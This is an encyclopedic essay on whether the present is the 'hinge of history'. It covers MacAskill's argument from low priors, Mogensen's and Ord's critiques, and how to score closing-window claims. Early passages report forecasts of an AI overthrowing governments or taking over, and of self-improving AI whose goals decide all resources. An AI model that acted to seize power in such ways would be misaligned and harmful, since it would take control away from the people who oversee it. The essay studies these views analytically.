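# Claims that the next few years are uniquely decisive, and how they have held up

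## What it means to call a period decisive

To call a period decisive is to say that what people do in it will shape the long-run future far more than what people do at most other times. Philosophers call such a period the "hinge of history", a phrase from Derek Parfit. Anyone who thinks the present is such a period has a reason to spend money and effort now instead of saving them for later. In the twentieth century, nuclear weapons were a major reason people took the idea seriously. Today people apply it mainly to artificial intelligence.

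In November 2026, for example, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and had recently joined OpenAI's board, gave a long podcast interview. According to the summary in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he sees a one-in-three chance that, if nobody slows down, there could within a year be a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) strong enough to overthrow the government. Christiano wants AI companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Otherwise, he argues, China could steal the system during an intelligence explosion, the very fast progress that follows once AI does the work of improving AI, and the companies could then no longer slow down even if they saw their models going wrong. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026)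 reported his lower figure for an actual takeover.

Remarks like these run together at least four claims, and people who argue about them often defend one and attack another:

- The hinge of history claim: people alive now are among the most influential who will ever live.
- The time of perils claim: the risk to humanity's survival is unusually high now, and will fall if humanity gets through.
- The value lock-in claim: those in power will soon be able to fix their values for the very long run.
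- The closing-window claim: a chance to act exists now, will end by about a given time, will be hard to regain, and would change the outcome if taken.

### How the four claims come apart

*Are We Living at the Hinge of History?* (MacAskill 2020) argues that a high risk that nobody can reduce would be of historical interest but would not bear on what anyone ought to do. Suppose astronomers found a huge asteroid with a one-in-ten chance of hitting Earth in two years, and no rocket could divert it and no shelter would help. The risk of extinction would be extraordinarily high, but spending money on it would do no good. Something similar was true in 1600, when an asteroid or a supervolcano could have ended humanity and nobody knew of the danger or could have done anything about it.

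Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, considers AI a different kind of case. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls the present the "most treacherous stretch of the journey" but rejects the idea that AI is a throw of dice with fixed odds of disaster, arguing that the odds depend on how developers build the systems and how societies govern them. He has an obvious interest in believing this, but the distinction is sound. The size of a risk and how far people can lower it are separate quantities, and a period can be high on one without being high on the other.

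The word "unusually" in the time of perils claim also matters, because the value of reducing risk now depends on how dangerous later centuries are. MacAskill cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord of about one in six for total existential risk this century, meaning the risk of extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. If all of that were extinction risk and every later century carried the same risk, humanity could expect to survive about five more centuries (5/6 + (5/6)² + (5/6)³ + ... = 5). Cutting this century's risk by one percentage point would add about six years to that expectation. If the risk instead dropped to one in 10,000 per century after this one, the same cut would add about 10,000 years. Heroic efforts to reduce today's risk are therefore worthwhile only if later centuries are much safer, and an argument that the present is dangerous does not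 show that they will be.

The hinge of history claim, as MacAskill states it, is that people alive now are among the most influential out of a truly astronomical number who will ever live. Great danger can even make this claim false. If humanity dies out in 2150, the total number of people will not be astronomical, however dangerous the 2020s were.

Values could be locked in without any threat to human survival. A government with AI police and soldiers might make its rule permanent while its population stayed healthy. A coming lock-in also doesn't make everyone alive influential, since a handful of people might decide the outcome without anyone else being able to influence them. People can also have great influence in quiet times. MacAskill allows that shaping people's values in 1600, including through religious institutions, may have been an opportunity for great influence, because values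 can persist for so long.

An opportunity can be closing without being decisive for humanity's future. If a language has only two elderly speakers left, a linguist can still record it, but the chance will end by a roughly known date and won't return, and the result depends on whether someone makes the recording. A decisive period, or "hinge of history", can also be long. Parfit thought it would last for centuries, which gives nobody a reason to hurry this year. So MacAskill could come to doubt the hinge of history claim and later, without inconsistency, work on closing opportunities. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse 2025) discusses windows of opportunity that close early, and treats value lock-in under a separate heading.

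### Where the idea comes from

Parfit wrote in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that "the next few centuries will be the most important in human history". He gave the claim its name in the second volume of *On What Matters* (2011), writing, "We live during the hinge of history." He based this on the speed of scientific and technological change over two hundred years and the power people would soon have to transform their surroundings, themselves and their successors. If they acted wisely, humanity would survive "its most dangerous and decisive period" and could then spread through the galaxy. In a 2015 talk at the Oxford Union, he said that if there are no other intelligent beings in the observable universe, this may be the critical period in the history of the universe, since only humans could start a galaxy-wide civilisation lasting billions of years, and "we could blow it".

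Parfit gave remarkably little argument for such a large claim. MacAskill finds none in Parfit's books and one in the talk. There, Parfit argues that a large asteroid, or one of several other disasters, could wipe out a species that lives on a single planet, so things will be less critical once people have settled on others.

The astronomer Carl Sagan supplied the other famous phrase, "the time of perils", in *Pale Blue Dot* (1994). He imagined a sequence that might repeat on many worlds. Intelligence evolves, discovers the laws of nature, and finds that this knowledge can save and take lives on a scale never seen before. Some civilisations set limits on what anyone may do and "safely pass through" this time, while others perish. MacAskill believes that Sagan influenced Parfit, though Parfit first stated the claim ten years before *Pale Blue Dot*.

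The value lock-in view owes most to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who write about AI. They argue that someone will build an AI able to improve its own intelligence, that each improvement will make it better at the next, and that within perhaps days or weeks it will surpass all of humanity combined. Its goals, or those of the people controlling it if they have managed to do so, will then decide what happens to all the resources within reach. MacAskill described a more general version in *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, a 2019 post on an online forum for effective altruists (people who try to work out how to do the most good). He suggested that the pivotal moment might be whenever people learn to engineer the values of the next generation, whether through AI, genetic engineering or advanced brainwashing.

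That post began with a puzzle about the longtermists MacAskill knew. Longtermists hold that effects on the very long-run future matter most in judging what we do, and he thought many of those he knew would also give the hinge of history claim a probability above 30%. But longtermism does not imply that the present is special. A longtermist could equally think that the crucial moment is centuries away and that we should save for it now. MacAskill turned the post into a chapter for a volume on Parfit's legacy, published in 2022. The chapter concludes that the claim is probably false, in part because so many people may be still to come that it would be a great coincidence for us to be among the most influential.

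### Influentialness

MacAskill replaced words like "important" and "critical" with "influential" because they are too vague to settle whether to act now or later. In his 2019 post, one time is more influential than another if a longtermist would rather give an extra unit of resources, which must be spent on direct work, to a longtermist living at the first time than to one living at the second. The chapter expresses the same idea as a quantity, defining a time's influentialness as how much expected good one can do with a unit of resources spent directly at that time.

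Influentialness comes from a model of giving by the economist Philip Trammell. In the model, spending an amount *x* at time *t* does good equal to *h*(*t*) · *x*^(1−η)/(1−η). Here *h*(*t*) is influentialness, a scale factor for the opportunities at that time, and η, here below 1, measures how quickly returns diminish. If η is one half, four times the money does twice the good. Money that has quadrupled by a later time will therefore do as much good there as the original sum would now, even if the later time is only half as influential.

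MacAskill then treats influentialness as a property of a person at a time, not of the time alone. A farmer in a remote part of the Central African Republic may have no chance to safeguard the long-run future, even if someone else living in the same year does.

He stresses four features of the definition, and each of them rules out something that people commonly mean by a decisive period.

Influentialness measures the amount of good a person could do, whether or not they do it. By this definition, someone in 1910 who knew what Hitler would become and could have talked him out of politics would have been highly influential, even if they chose not to do so.

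Whether a period is decisive also depends on what people know. A hunter-gatherer may have had a chance to change the whole future of the species without any way of knowing it. MacAskill calls such a moment pivotal but not influential, because the hunter-gatherer could not have turned resources into expected good. The same could be true today if people are bad at predicting the effects of their actions or mistaken about what is valuable. They might then do better to leave their resources to successors who know more, even if those successors live at a less pivotal time.

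The probabilities in "expected good" are our own, even when we judge people who will have better evidence than we do. In MacAskill's example, you hold one unit of resources, which will produce 1 unit of value if you choose rightly and nothing if you choose wrongly. You think you have a 60% chance of choosing rightly, so spending it yourself has an expected value of 0.6. You think some later person would have an 80% chance, so the same unit in that person's hands has an expected value of 0.8. You should pass it on, and you should be willing to give up as much as 0.2 units of value to do so. If the good done is proportional to the amount spent, you should pass it on even if up to a quarter of it gets lost on the way.

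The same calculation works if later people have better options rather than better judgement. Say your best option now is worth 1, and a later person has an even chance of a best option worth 2 or one worth 0.5. Waiting is worth 1.25, so it is better than spending now. If the chance of the better option is only 10%, waiting is worth 0.65 and spending now is better. The method's weakness is that all these figures are the giver's guesses. A giver who suspects that later generations will have worse values must use a number lower than 80%, and may then have no case for passing anything on.

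Finally, influentialness counts only direct spending, not investment. At a real return of 5% a year, money grows about 17,000-fold over 200 years. If investment counted, earlier people would nearly always rank as more influential, whatever the opportunities in their own time, because they could invest and pass a larger sum to whoever lived at a better time.

The definition is still imprecise. A "unit of resources" might be a fixed sum or a fixed share of the world's wealth, and the two can rank periods differently, because a thousand dollars was a far larger part of the world economy in 1600 than it is now. Mogensen (2022), in *The Hinge of History Hypothesis*, replied to MacAskill that the definition contains important unresolved ambiguities, and criticised both of MacAskill's arguments against the hinge of history claim.

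### Closing windows and how to score them

People can check the closing-window claim against events much sooner than they can check claims about all of history, provided they take it apart. It has four parts:

1. An opening exists: people can do something now that would help.
2. The opening will end by about a stated time.
3. Once it has ended, people will find it hard to reopen.
4. Acting before then would change the outcome.

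Christiano's remarks include a choice that is still open (the companies can slow down), a date (the dangerous systems may be a year away), an event that would end the choice (a theft would take it out of the companies' hands) and a way to prevent that (a pause to tighten security). Most public warnings are less complete. The UK Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) quotes Andy Burnham as saying that the world is approaching "a dangerous tipping point", at which AI could improve itself without human direction, and that nations must urgently agree to keep control. Burnham gave no date, so nobody can show that he was wrong about the timing.

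Claims of this kind are very old. In the third century BC the statesman Li Si urged the king of Qin, one of several rival Chinese states, to conquer the others at once. "This is the one moment in 10,000 ages," he said, in a passage that MacAskill quotes as an example of how large one's own time looms. Li Si warned that if the king delayed, the other lords would recover and form an alliance, and after that not even a ruler with the virtues of the legendary Yellow Emperor could annex their lands. The king attacked, and by 221 BC he had unified China. Li Si was evidently right that the king had an opening he could use. We cannot know whether it was about to close, because the king did not wait. The Qin dynasty collapsed some fifteen years later, and the Han dynasty reunited the empire within a few years of that. This counts only slightly against Li Si's claim that the chance would never return,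 since the Han were reuniting states that Qin had already joined.

Each part of Li Si's claim should be scored separately, because a single verdict of "right" or "wrong" would lose most of this detail. The scoring also has to allow for warnings that worked. If people heed a warning and avert the disaster, its absence is no evidence that the warning was mistaken. But without a limit on this allowance, no warning could ever fail, so the scorer has to ask whether the action actually prevented a disaster. Before 1 January 2000, programmers around the world repaired software that stored years as two digits, and the date passed with few failures. Some countries that spent far less on repairs, including Italy, also had few failures, which casts doubt on how much the repairs prevented. Where no such comparison exists, the scorer should enter "unknown".

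Christiano's one in three applies only if nobody slows down, so a real slowdown would leave the forecast untested. Suppose nobody does, and a critic puts the chance at 2%. A year that ends without a government-toppling AI is 98% likely on the critic's view and 67% likely on Christiano's. After such a year, an observer who began evenly divided between them should favour the critic by about 60 to 40. That is a modest shift, so it takes a run of such forecasts to learn much about the people who make them.

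The second part of a closing-window claim, the date, can mean two different things. It may be a hard deadline, after which action is impossible or no longer works. Rabies vaccine nearly always saves a patient who gets it soon after the bite, and almost never one who already has symptoms. Or the loss may be gradual, with each year of delay making success harder or smaller but never impossible. A smoker who quits at fifty gains less than one who quits at forty, but still gains a good deal. Campaigners have an incentive to describe gradual losses as deadlines, because deadlines get attention, but this backfires when the date passes and action turns out to be still possible. Scorers can make the opposite mistake of dismissing a claim of gradual loss because people succeeded after the date. Late success refutes a hard deadline but is compatible with a gradual loss, so scorers need to check how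 much harder or smaller the delay made that success.

MacAskill's own case for patience accepts that the drawbacks of delay grow over time. Each generation that waits leaves a little less future to influence, and he expects the growth of knowledge to slow eventually, so at some point further waiting will lose more than it gains. He thinks that point is probably far off, but a hard deadline a year or ten years away would immediately overturn his case for waiting.

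### The Collingridge dilemma

New technologies tend to be easiest to change when people know least about their effects. The British scholar David Collingridge described this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, few people depend on it and changing its course is easy, but nobody can yet tell which changes it needs. By the time the harms are plain, industries, habits and laws have grown up around it, so change is slow and expensive. One of Collingridge's examples was a British royal commission in the first decade of the twentieth century, which thought the car's most serious problem was the dust it threw up from untarred roads.

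Some AI researchers believe that their field faces an extreme form of the dilemma. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%, and the essay's full title adds that the answers will not come "until it's too late". If that is right, the evidence that would justify acting will arrive only when acting can no longer help, so insisting on waiting for it is in effect a decision not to act. But people can make the same argument for any early alarm, including a mistaken one, so the dilemma alone cannot show that a particular alarm is sound.

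Suppose the giver has a 60% chance of choosing well and the successor has an 80% chance, but the opportunity may disappear before the successor can use it. If the chance of that is one in four, the two options are equal, since 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. If it is higher, the giver should act now, despite knowing less. The choice therefore depends on how fast knowledge is growing and how fast the opportunity is shrinking, and people who disagree about urgency may agree on one of these estimates and differ only on the other. Collingridge advised slowing the second by choosing technologies and decisions that people can easily undo, so that steering stays easy until they know more.

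## The argument that our time is unlikely to be the most influential

A donor weighing what they could learn by waiting against the opportunity they could lose also needs to estimate how likely it is that the present is special. MacAskill thinks the prior, meaning the probability assigned before looking at particular evidence about nuclear weapons, engineered viruses or AI, should be tiny, and that the evidence so far is too weak to raise it very far. He tests the full hinge of history claim, which assumes an astronomically large future population, and suggests reading "among the most influential" as being among the top million people.

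### Setting the prior

MacAskill sets the prior using Bostrom's self-sampling assumption, under which you should reason as if you were a random member of your reference class. If the class has *n* members and *m* of them have some property, your prior for having that property is *m*/*n*. For example, if you live in Scotland and know nothing about how funny you are, your chance of being among the 100 funniest people there is 100 in 5.4 million. Few people would object to that, and MacAskill applies the same rule to influence, with everyone who will ever live as the reference class.

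That class may be enormous. The Earth will stay habitable for something like a billion years. Even if only a billion people lived in each century, far fewer than now, 10,000 trillion people would be still to come. If humanity also settled one in a thousand of the Milky Way's hundred billion stars, with as many people around each, the total would reach a trillion trillion, and billions of other galaxies are within reach.

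A million people out of a trillion trillion is one in a million trillion, or 10⁻¹⁸, which is about the chance of dealing three royal flushes in a row. If only a hundred trillion people are to come, the prior is one in 100 million, roughly the chance of winning a lottery. MacAskill's argument doesn't require either figure to be accurate, only that the future population be huge.

The reasoning resembles the Doomsday argument, in which you treat yourself as a random member of all the people who will ever live. You would then be extremely unlikely to be among the first hundred billion of a trillion trillion people, so there will probably never be that many. One way to block this conclusion is the self-indication assumption, under which you give more weight to a possible world the more people it contains. This extra weight exactly cancels the improbability of being early in a populous world. MacAskill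 accepts the assumption and so rejects the Doomsday argument, but he thinks his own argument is unaffected, because we can still ask where we stand in the population, whatever its size.

### Why the claim is "fishy"

It can be reasonable to believe something that had a tiny prior probability. If you shuffle a pack of cards and deal it face up, the sequence you see had a prior probability of about 1 in 10⁶⁸, yet you are right to believe your eyes. But if the cards came out in perfect order, with each suit in turn running from two to ace, anyone would stop believing that the pack had been well shuffled, even though a good shuffle is as likely to produce that order as any other.

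MacAskill calls the perfect order "fishy". It has a rival explanation, which is that the dealer didn't shuffle. Suppose you were 99.9% sure that the dealer had shuffled, and that an unshuffled pack has an even chance of being in perfect order. The probability that the dealer failed to shuffle and the cards came out in order is 0.001 × 0.5, or 1 in 2,000. The probability that the dealer shuffled and they came out in order is about 1 in 10⁶⁸. A particular jumbled sequence has no such rival explanation, because an unshuffled pack is no more likely than a shuffled one to produce it.

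Bad reasoning could also explain the belief that we are at the hinge of history. People often misjudge the long-run importance of events, partly because they can see what is happening around them much more easily than what will happen later. Such errors can easily lead people to think their own time is the crucial one, a conclusion that only the few people for whom it is true would reach by good reasoning. MacAskill concludes that the evidence for the hinge of history claim is "almost certainly a false positive".

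His 2019 post attached a rough number to this. Suppose that people at the hinge would be certain to have strong-looking evidence of it, and that people in one of the past hundred centuries had equally strong-looking evidence without being at the hinge. The evidence is then 100 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, which raises a prior of one in 100 million only to about one in a million. An argument that feels convincing can raise the probability by a larger factor only if people at ordinary times meet arguments that feel equally convincing less often than one century in a hundred.

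### How much evidence the claim needs

The 100 in that calculation is a Bayes factor, which is the probability of the evidence if a claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Multiplying the prior odds by the Bayes factor gives the new odds. (A footnote in MacAskill's chapter gives a different formula, for the new odds, but the chapter's figures fit the standard definition.) Raising a probability from one in 100 million to one in ten means raising the odds from about 1:100,000,000 to 1:9, which takes a Bayes factor of roughly 10 million.

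For comparison, a randomised trial that just reaches the usual standard of statistical significance, *p* = 0.05, gives a factor of about 3, and statisticians who follow Harold Jeffreys call a factor of 100 "decisive". The case for a time of perils or a coming value lock-in consists of informal arguments about future events. These arguments do not rest on experiments or well-understood physical mechanisms, they seldom extrapolate a trend, and MacAskill thought that few outsiders had criticised them in depth. He could not see why they should get three million times the weight of a decent trial.

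The comparison is less damaging than it looks. A result at *p* = 0.05 is about the weakest that most journals will treat as positive, and the strength of independent evidence multiplies, so fifteen such results would together shift the odds by a factor of 14 million. Ordinary observation can provide even stronger evidence. Someone who checks a lottery ticket against the published numbers may go from a one in 100 million chance of having won to near certainty in a few seconds, because losing tickets almost never look like winning ones.

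So the required factor is large but not out of reach in principle. It is hard to say how often people at ordinary times would have had evidence like ours, because the answer depends on how narrowly we describe that evidence. "Thoughtful people believe that this is the decisive moment" is true of many centuries, while "governments own weapons that might kill most of humanity" is true only of the last hundred years. But the narrower description helps only if what it picks out gives people today unusual power over the future, and showing that takes a detailed argument about nuclear war or AI. MacAskill admits that a full treatment would go through the arguments of Bostrom, Ord and others at length, and he does not do so. He relies on the prior being so low that the details could hardly matter, so the prior is the obvious part of his argument to challenge.

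### Mogensen's correction

Mogensen replied to MacAskill in the journal *Analysis* in 2023, objecting, among other things, that MacAskill assesses a different claim from Parfit's. Parfit thought the present decisive because humanity might not survive it, whereas MacAskill's version of the claim includes the assumption that humanity survives and goes on to fill the galaxy. If we knew that version to be true, we would know that extinction was not coming, so nobody would have an urgent reason to lower the risk of extinction this century.

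There is an easy repair. The claim can refer to the *expected* number of future people, which can be astronomical even if there is a serious chance that everyone dies soon. But Mogensen shows that the tiny prior does not survive the repair. Let *N* be the number of people from now on, counted in millions. If we knew that *N* was some number *n*, the self-sampling assumption would give us a chance of 1/*n* of being in the top million. Since we do not know *N*, we have to average that chance over all the sizes the future might have:

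P(top million) = Σ (1/*n*) · P(*N* = *n*) = E(1/*N*)

The probability of being in the top million is E(1/*N*), where *N* is the total number of people in millions. Averaging the sizes first and then dividing gives 1/E(*N*), which can be very different. Suppose the future has an even chance of containing one million people or a trillion. The average is about 500 billion people, so 1/E(*N*) is 1 in 500,000. But in half of the cases there are only a million people and everyone is in the top million, so the true probability is just over a half.

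Mogensen's own example is closer to our situation. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the 7.7 billion people of the present generation are the last. That possibility alone contributes 0.1 × 1/7,700, or about 1 in 77,000, to the average, however many people there are in the other cases. This is thirteen orders of magnitude higher than MacAskill's one in a million trillion. The 10% may well be too high, but even a one-in-a-million chance would give a prior of about 1 in 7.7 billion, which is eight orders of magnitude higher than MacAskill's figure.

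The formula Mogensen rejects is correct for someone who accepts the self-indication assumption, as MacAskill does, and has no idea when they live. In the example with either a million people or a million million, that assumption initially makes the populous world a million times more likely than the small one. The chance of being in the top million is then 1 in 500,000, exactly 1/E(*N*). If this person learns that they are among the first million people, the two worlds become equally likely again, because they were certain to be among the first million in the small world and had a one in a million chance of it in the populous one. Their chance of being in the top million returns to about a half. We do know when we live, so Mogensen's average is the right one for us.

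MacAskill might try to restore a low prior by counting past people. At least 100 billion people have lived, so the chance of being among the million most influential so far is at most 1 in 100,000. Mogensen gives two reasons why this does not help. First, someone deciding whether to spend or save can pass money only to future people, so past people matter only as evidence about future ones. Second, MacAskill's other argument, from the trend of rising knowledge, depends on our being more influential than earlier generations, so he already accepts one claim about our special place that the same rule makes very improbable.

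### What remains if the future is long

Nearly all the probability that Mogensen adds comes from worlds in which humanity dies out early. William Kiely had raised similar points in the online discussion of the 2019 post, and MacAskill, replying to him, accepted that he had averaged wrongly. But he argued that being the most influential person in a small world matters much less than being the most influential in a vast one. Longtermists should therefore use the prior for worlds with vast populations, since those are the ones that matter to their choices, and that prior is as low as before.

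Kiely objected that a world may be small because its people failed. A generation that could have prevented its own extinction, but did not, still had the power to secure a vast future. This seems right, since influentialness depends on what people could do, not on what they do.

MacAskill's argument is stronger against the other half of Parfit's view, which seems to have been that *if* humanity survives the next few centuries, the people alive now will have been among the most influential of trillions upon trillions. MacAskill points out that anyone who believes this, and does not think our destruction is extremely likely, must give the full hinge of history claim a substantial probability, probably above 10%. Mogensen's correction does not help this conditional claim, because among worlds with a trillion trillion people, the prior probability of being among the most influential million is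 still 10⁻¹⁸.

But most of the improbability in that figure comes from our living at the start of a long history, which everyone who expects a long history already accepts. If a trillion trillion people will ever live, a random one of them has a chance of only about 1 in 10 trillion of being among the first hundred billion or so, as we would be. Now suppose that the million most influential people all live early. Our chance of being one of them, given that we are early, is then a million in a hundred billion, or 1 in 100,000. Living early therefore accounts for thirteen of the eighteen orders of magnitude, and being influential for only five. Several readers of the 2019 post concluded that our being early is the suspicious part. On that view, a consistent follower of the self-sampling rule should doubt that the future will be long, or that we are where we seem to be in it, before doubting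 that early people have great influence. MacAskill grants that living so early, while humanity is small and confined to one planet, justifies a major move away from the prior.

The low prior is also hard to reconcile with high estimates of present danger. For humanity to have an even chance of lasting a billion years at a constant risk of extinction, that risk must be no more than about 7 in 100 million per century. Someone who thinks humanity will probably last that long, and that the danger we face is not unusual, must therefore think this century's risk is roughly that low. Ord's estimate for this century, which covers more than extinction, is one in six, over two million times higher.

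Ord complained that MacAskill's method proves too much, because it leaves almost no chance of extinction or permanent lock-in in the next century, even after one has looked at the evidence. Ord said that this also felt fishy. When another critic later made a similar point, MacAskill replied that there were several ways out. The risk might be nearly zero, or the future might be short. The risk might be high now but harder to reduce than it will be later, or later generations might have other, equally powerful ways to affect the future. Thinking about it had led him to put the existential risk from nuclear war this century below 0.1%. He also agreed that we should move away from the prior to some extent. These replies are consistent, but the last two ways out depend on estimates of how much people can do about particular dangers, which cannot be derived from a rule about random sampling.

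### Ord's prior

In his comments on the 2019 post, Ord argued that the uniform prior, which treats every person or century alike, was the wrong choice for a history with no known end, and that the probability should decline as one looks further ahead. Some events, such as human extinction or somebody locking in their values, can happen only once, so one that happens in the third century from now cannot also happen in the thirtieth. Such events are therefore more likely to happen in an early century than a late one, even if the danger in each century is the same.

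Ord estimated the chance of a pivotal event using a standard method for events that have not happened yet. The method treats the chance per period as unknown and revises the estimate after each period without the event. If every value between 0 and 1 starts out equally likely, the chance in the next period after *n* periods without the event is 1/(*n*+2), which is Laplace's rule of succession. Ord preferred the Jeffreys prior, which puts more weight on values close to 0 and 1 and gives 1/(2*n*+2). *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries, so the chance of a pivotal event in this one would be about 1 in 2,000 under Laplace's rule and 1 in 4,000 under the Jeffreys prior.

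Ord then argued that time should be measured in human lives instead of years. About a twentieth of all the people who have ever lived are alive today, so by this measure the coming century is more like one twentieth of human history than one two-thousandth. That puts the chance at about 5% on Laplace's rule or 2.5% on the Jeffreys prior. Fairly modest evidence could then raise it above 10%.

MacAskill thinks the proposal is a distraction. He agrees that earlier people are more likely to be influential, but says the reasons for this, such as our living on one planet, should be treated as evidence, not built into a prior. He also lists technical faults in the proposal.

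One problem is that the answer depends on when you start counting. With centuries as the unit, Ord's formula gives roughly 1 in 240 if you start at the first farming, about 120 centuries ago, and about 1 in 7 if you start at the industrial revolution. Ord said that counting lives instead reduces the problem, because so few people lived in the earliest times.

Another problem is that the method gives inconsistent results when applied to several hypotheses at once. It gives "somebody will lock in fascist values this century" the same probability as "somebody will lock in some values", and does the same for Kantian values and any other specific set. Ord accepted that the method needs to be modified here, so that each hypothesis starts from its own prior and the rule is used only to lower that probability as time passes without the event.

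MacAskill also objects that Ord's prior treats "most influential" differently from "funniest" or "most beautiful". If the first human being had used Laplace's rule to estimate the chance of being the strongest person ever, they would have got 50%, even if billions of people were certain to follow. The probabilities also need not add up to 1. For a history of exactly three people, the rule gives them chances of 1/2, 1/6 and 1/12 of being the most influential. These add up to 3/4, although one of the three must be the most influential. Ord answered that he would not use the rule for superlatives in a population of known size. He meant it for events such as extinction, which rule out later ones, and the remaining 1/4 is then the chance that no such event occurs.

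Ord seems to have the stronger argument about extinction and lock-in. But a high chance of a pivotal event this century does not by itself make us influential, because we may be unable to affect the event, as with the unstoppable asteroid. That is why MacAskill set a prior directly on influence.

His last and most serious objection is that, on Ord's prior, the pivotal event would very probably have happened already. Laplace's rule gives only a 1 in 2,001 chance that 2,000 centuries would pass without it. The Jeffreys prior gives about 1 in 80, or about 1 in 8 if time is measured in lives instead of centuries. Its absence so far is some evidence that Ord's model is wrong, which weakens his suggestion that even a sceptic should give the model some weight. Suppose a sceptic starts with 10% confidence in Ord's model and 90% in one on which a pivotal event at any given time is extremely unlikely.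 After taking this evidence into account, the sceptic's probability of a pivotal event this century is about 1 in 3,000 if time is measured in lives, but only about 1 in 3 million if it is measured in centuries. Ord conceded in the discussion that combining the models this way would reduce or even remove the effect he had claimed.

No choice of prior seems neutral. A uniform prior over people and a declining prior over events both look like natural ways to express ignorance, but the probabilities they give to our time being the most influential differ by many orders of magnitude.

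### The next thousand years

Someone deciding whether to give now or later can avoid most of this dispute. The decision depends on how much good resources can do now compared with later times to which we could pass them on. Comparisons with Roman emperors, or with people a million years from now whom no bequest could reach, are therefore irrelevant to it. Greg Lewis, another reader of the 2019 post, made this objection, and MacAskill accepts it. He therefore also considers the narrower claim that we are among the very most influential of the people who will live over the next 1,000 years.

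He argues against the weaker claim that we are merely at *an* enormously influential time. If a later time will be even more influential, a longtermist would want to pass resources on to it, so it still matters whether ours is the most influential. He adds that the weaker claim is inconsistent with Bostrom and Yudkowsky's account of superintelligence, in which its arrival decides everything that follows. Anyone who cannot believe that ours is the most influential time of all must therefore reject that account as well, and may then act very differently.

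MacAskill still thinks the restricted claim has a low prior probability. It covers between billions and hundreds of billions of people, and if the number is a hundred billion, the prior of being in the top million is 1 in 100,000. He also warns against treating the 1,000 years as a fixed limit, because a fund that survived longer might come to own a significant share of the world's wealth, and even a small chance of that could be worth a great deal. That possibility is in tension with the rest of his argument. A person who can turn modest savings into a large share of the world's wealth has far more power than nearly everybody who comes later. So if it is suspicious to find ourselves in a uniquely good position to spend, it is also suspicious to find ourselves in a uniquely good position to save.

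The 1 in 100,000 prior also has little relevance to a philanthropist deciding when to give, because it is the chance that a given person is among the most influential million of a hundred billion people. *Some initial thoughts on “Are We Living At The Hinge Of History”?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, has a simpler calculation. Suppose that the next 1,000 years contain one 20-year period in which philanthropists should spend instead of saving. The prior that we are in it is 20 in 1,000, or 1 in 50. That justifies some scepticism, but not an overwhelming amount, and the post suggests that it would justify spending at least some money now even without further evidence.

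The table shows how much evidence each version of the question would need before the answer reached one in ten.

| What the prior is about | Prior | Bayes factor needed to reach one in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Being in the top million, with a trillion trillion people to come | 1 in 10¹⁸ | about 10¹⁷ |
| The same, with a hundred trillion people to come | 1 in 100 million | about 11 million |
| The same, with a 10% chance that the present generation is the last | 1 in 77,000 | about 8,600 |
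| Living in the best 20 years of the next 1,000 for spending | 1 in 50 | about 5 |
| A pivotal event this century, on Ord's prior, counting lives | 1 in 40 | about 4 |

A single trial at *p* = 0.05 would not quite be enough for either of the last two rows, but two independent trials would. The rows are about different things, and someone could consistently accept all of them, each on its own assumptions. Much of the disagreement about the prior is about which of them "the hinge of history" refers to. Roussos, Adler and colleagues (2025), in *When and What Is the "Hinge of History"?*, examined six definitions from philosophers, futurists and activists, and added their own, based on decision theory. They asked whether each definition centres on human agency, bears on decisions and has implications for the use of resources, and found that none fully met all three criteria.

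The extremely low prior therefore applies only to the claim that we are among the most influential people in a vast future, and even then only if we assume that the first people in history are as likely as the last to be among them. The claim that the coming decades are a better time to spend than the centuries after them faces only a modest burden of proof. MacAskill himself has moved away from this style of argument. He told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that reasoning from how things work in detail had predicted events better, on the coronavirus and solar power as well as on AI.

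A shorter claimed window requires stronger evidence. Over the same 1,000 years, the prior probability that the best time to spend falls in one particular year is 1 in 1,000, and raising it to 1 in 10 takes a Bayes factor of about 110. A giver who doubts that any fund could keep its purpose for more than a century needs weaker evidence, because 20 years is then a fifth of the time available.

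## Reasons to think this period differs from others

Evidence about the present can outweigh even a fairly low prior, and some of it supports the hinge of history claim while some counts against it. MacAskill's second argument against the claim doesn't depend on priors. He argues that people have become more influential over time, mainly because their knowledge and opportunities have grown, and that both will probably keep growing. So the people to whom we could pass our resources will probably have more influence than we do.

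### The argument from rising knowledge

MacAskill first compares people today with a well-educated European in 1600, who believed that witches could raise storms, werewolves lived in Belgium, and a murdered body would bleed if the murderer came near. This person knew of few threats to humanity's survival and could have done nothing about them. MacAskill gives most weight to their morals. They thought slavery was natural, approved of torturing heretics, and held that women and people of other races and religions mattered less. If they had money to do good with, we should wish they had passed it on to us.

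MacAskill admits that 1920 and 1970 are less clear-cut comparisons, because by then people could foresee some of the risks from new technology. But they could do little about engineered viruses or misaligned AI, and they lacked much of what we now know. Scientists worked out the idea of nuclear winter only in the 1980s, and reached a consensus on human-caused climate change between the 1970s and the 1990s. Population ethics, the study of how to value lives that may or may not come to exist, became a serious field only after Parfit's 1984 book. MacAskill doubts that, without it, anyone would have reliably put preventing extinction ahead of other good causes.

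MacAskill runs the same check on people who only want to help their contemporaries. He thinks their influence has risen, even though the world has grown richer and solved many of its easier problems. In the 1920s nobody could have bought cheap lifesaving medicines for the world's poorest people, because the medicines did not exist. By the 1970s they did, and some opportunities, such as eradicating smallpox, were superb, but donors had no reliable way of telling them apart from the many aid projects that failed.

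We still have much to learn. MacAskill's list of open questions includes how likely civilisation is to recover from a great disaster, and how to weigh a tiny probability of an enormous good. Parfit thought that ethics without religion was at a very early stage, and hoped it would progress greatly. This is in tension with his view that we live at the hinge of history, because if he was right about ethics, later generations will know much better than we do how to use what we leave them.

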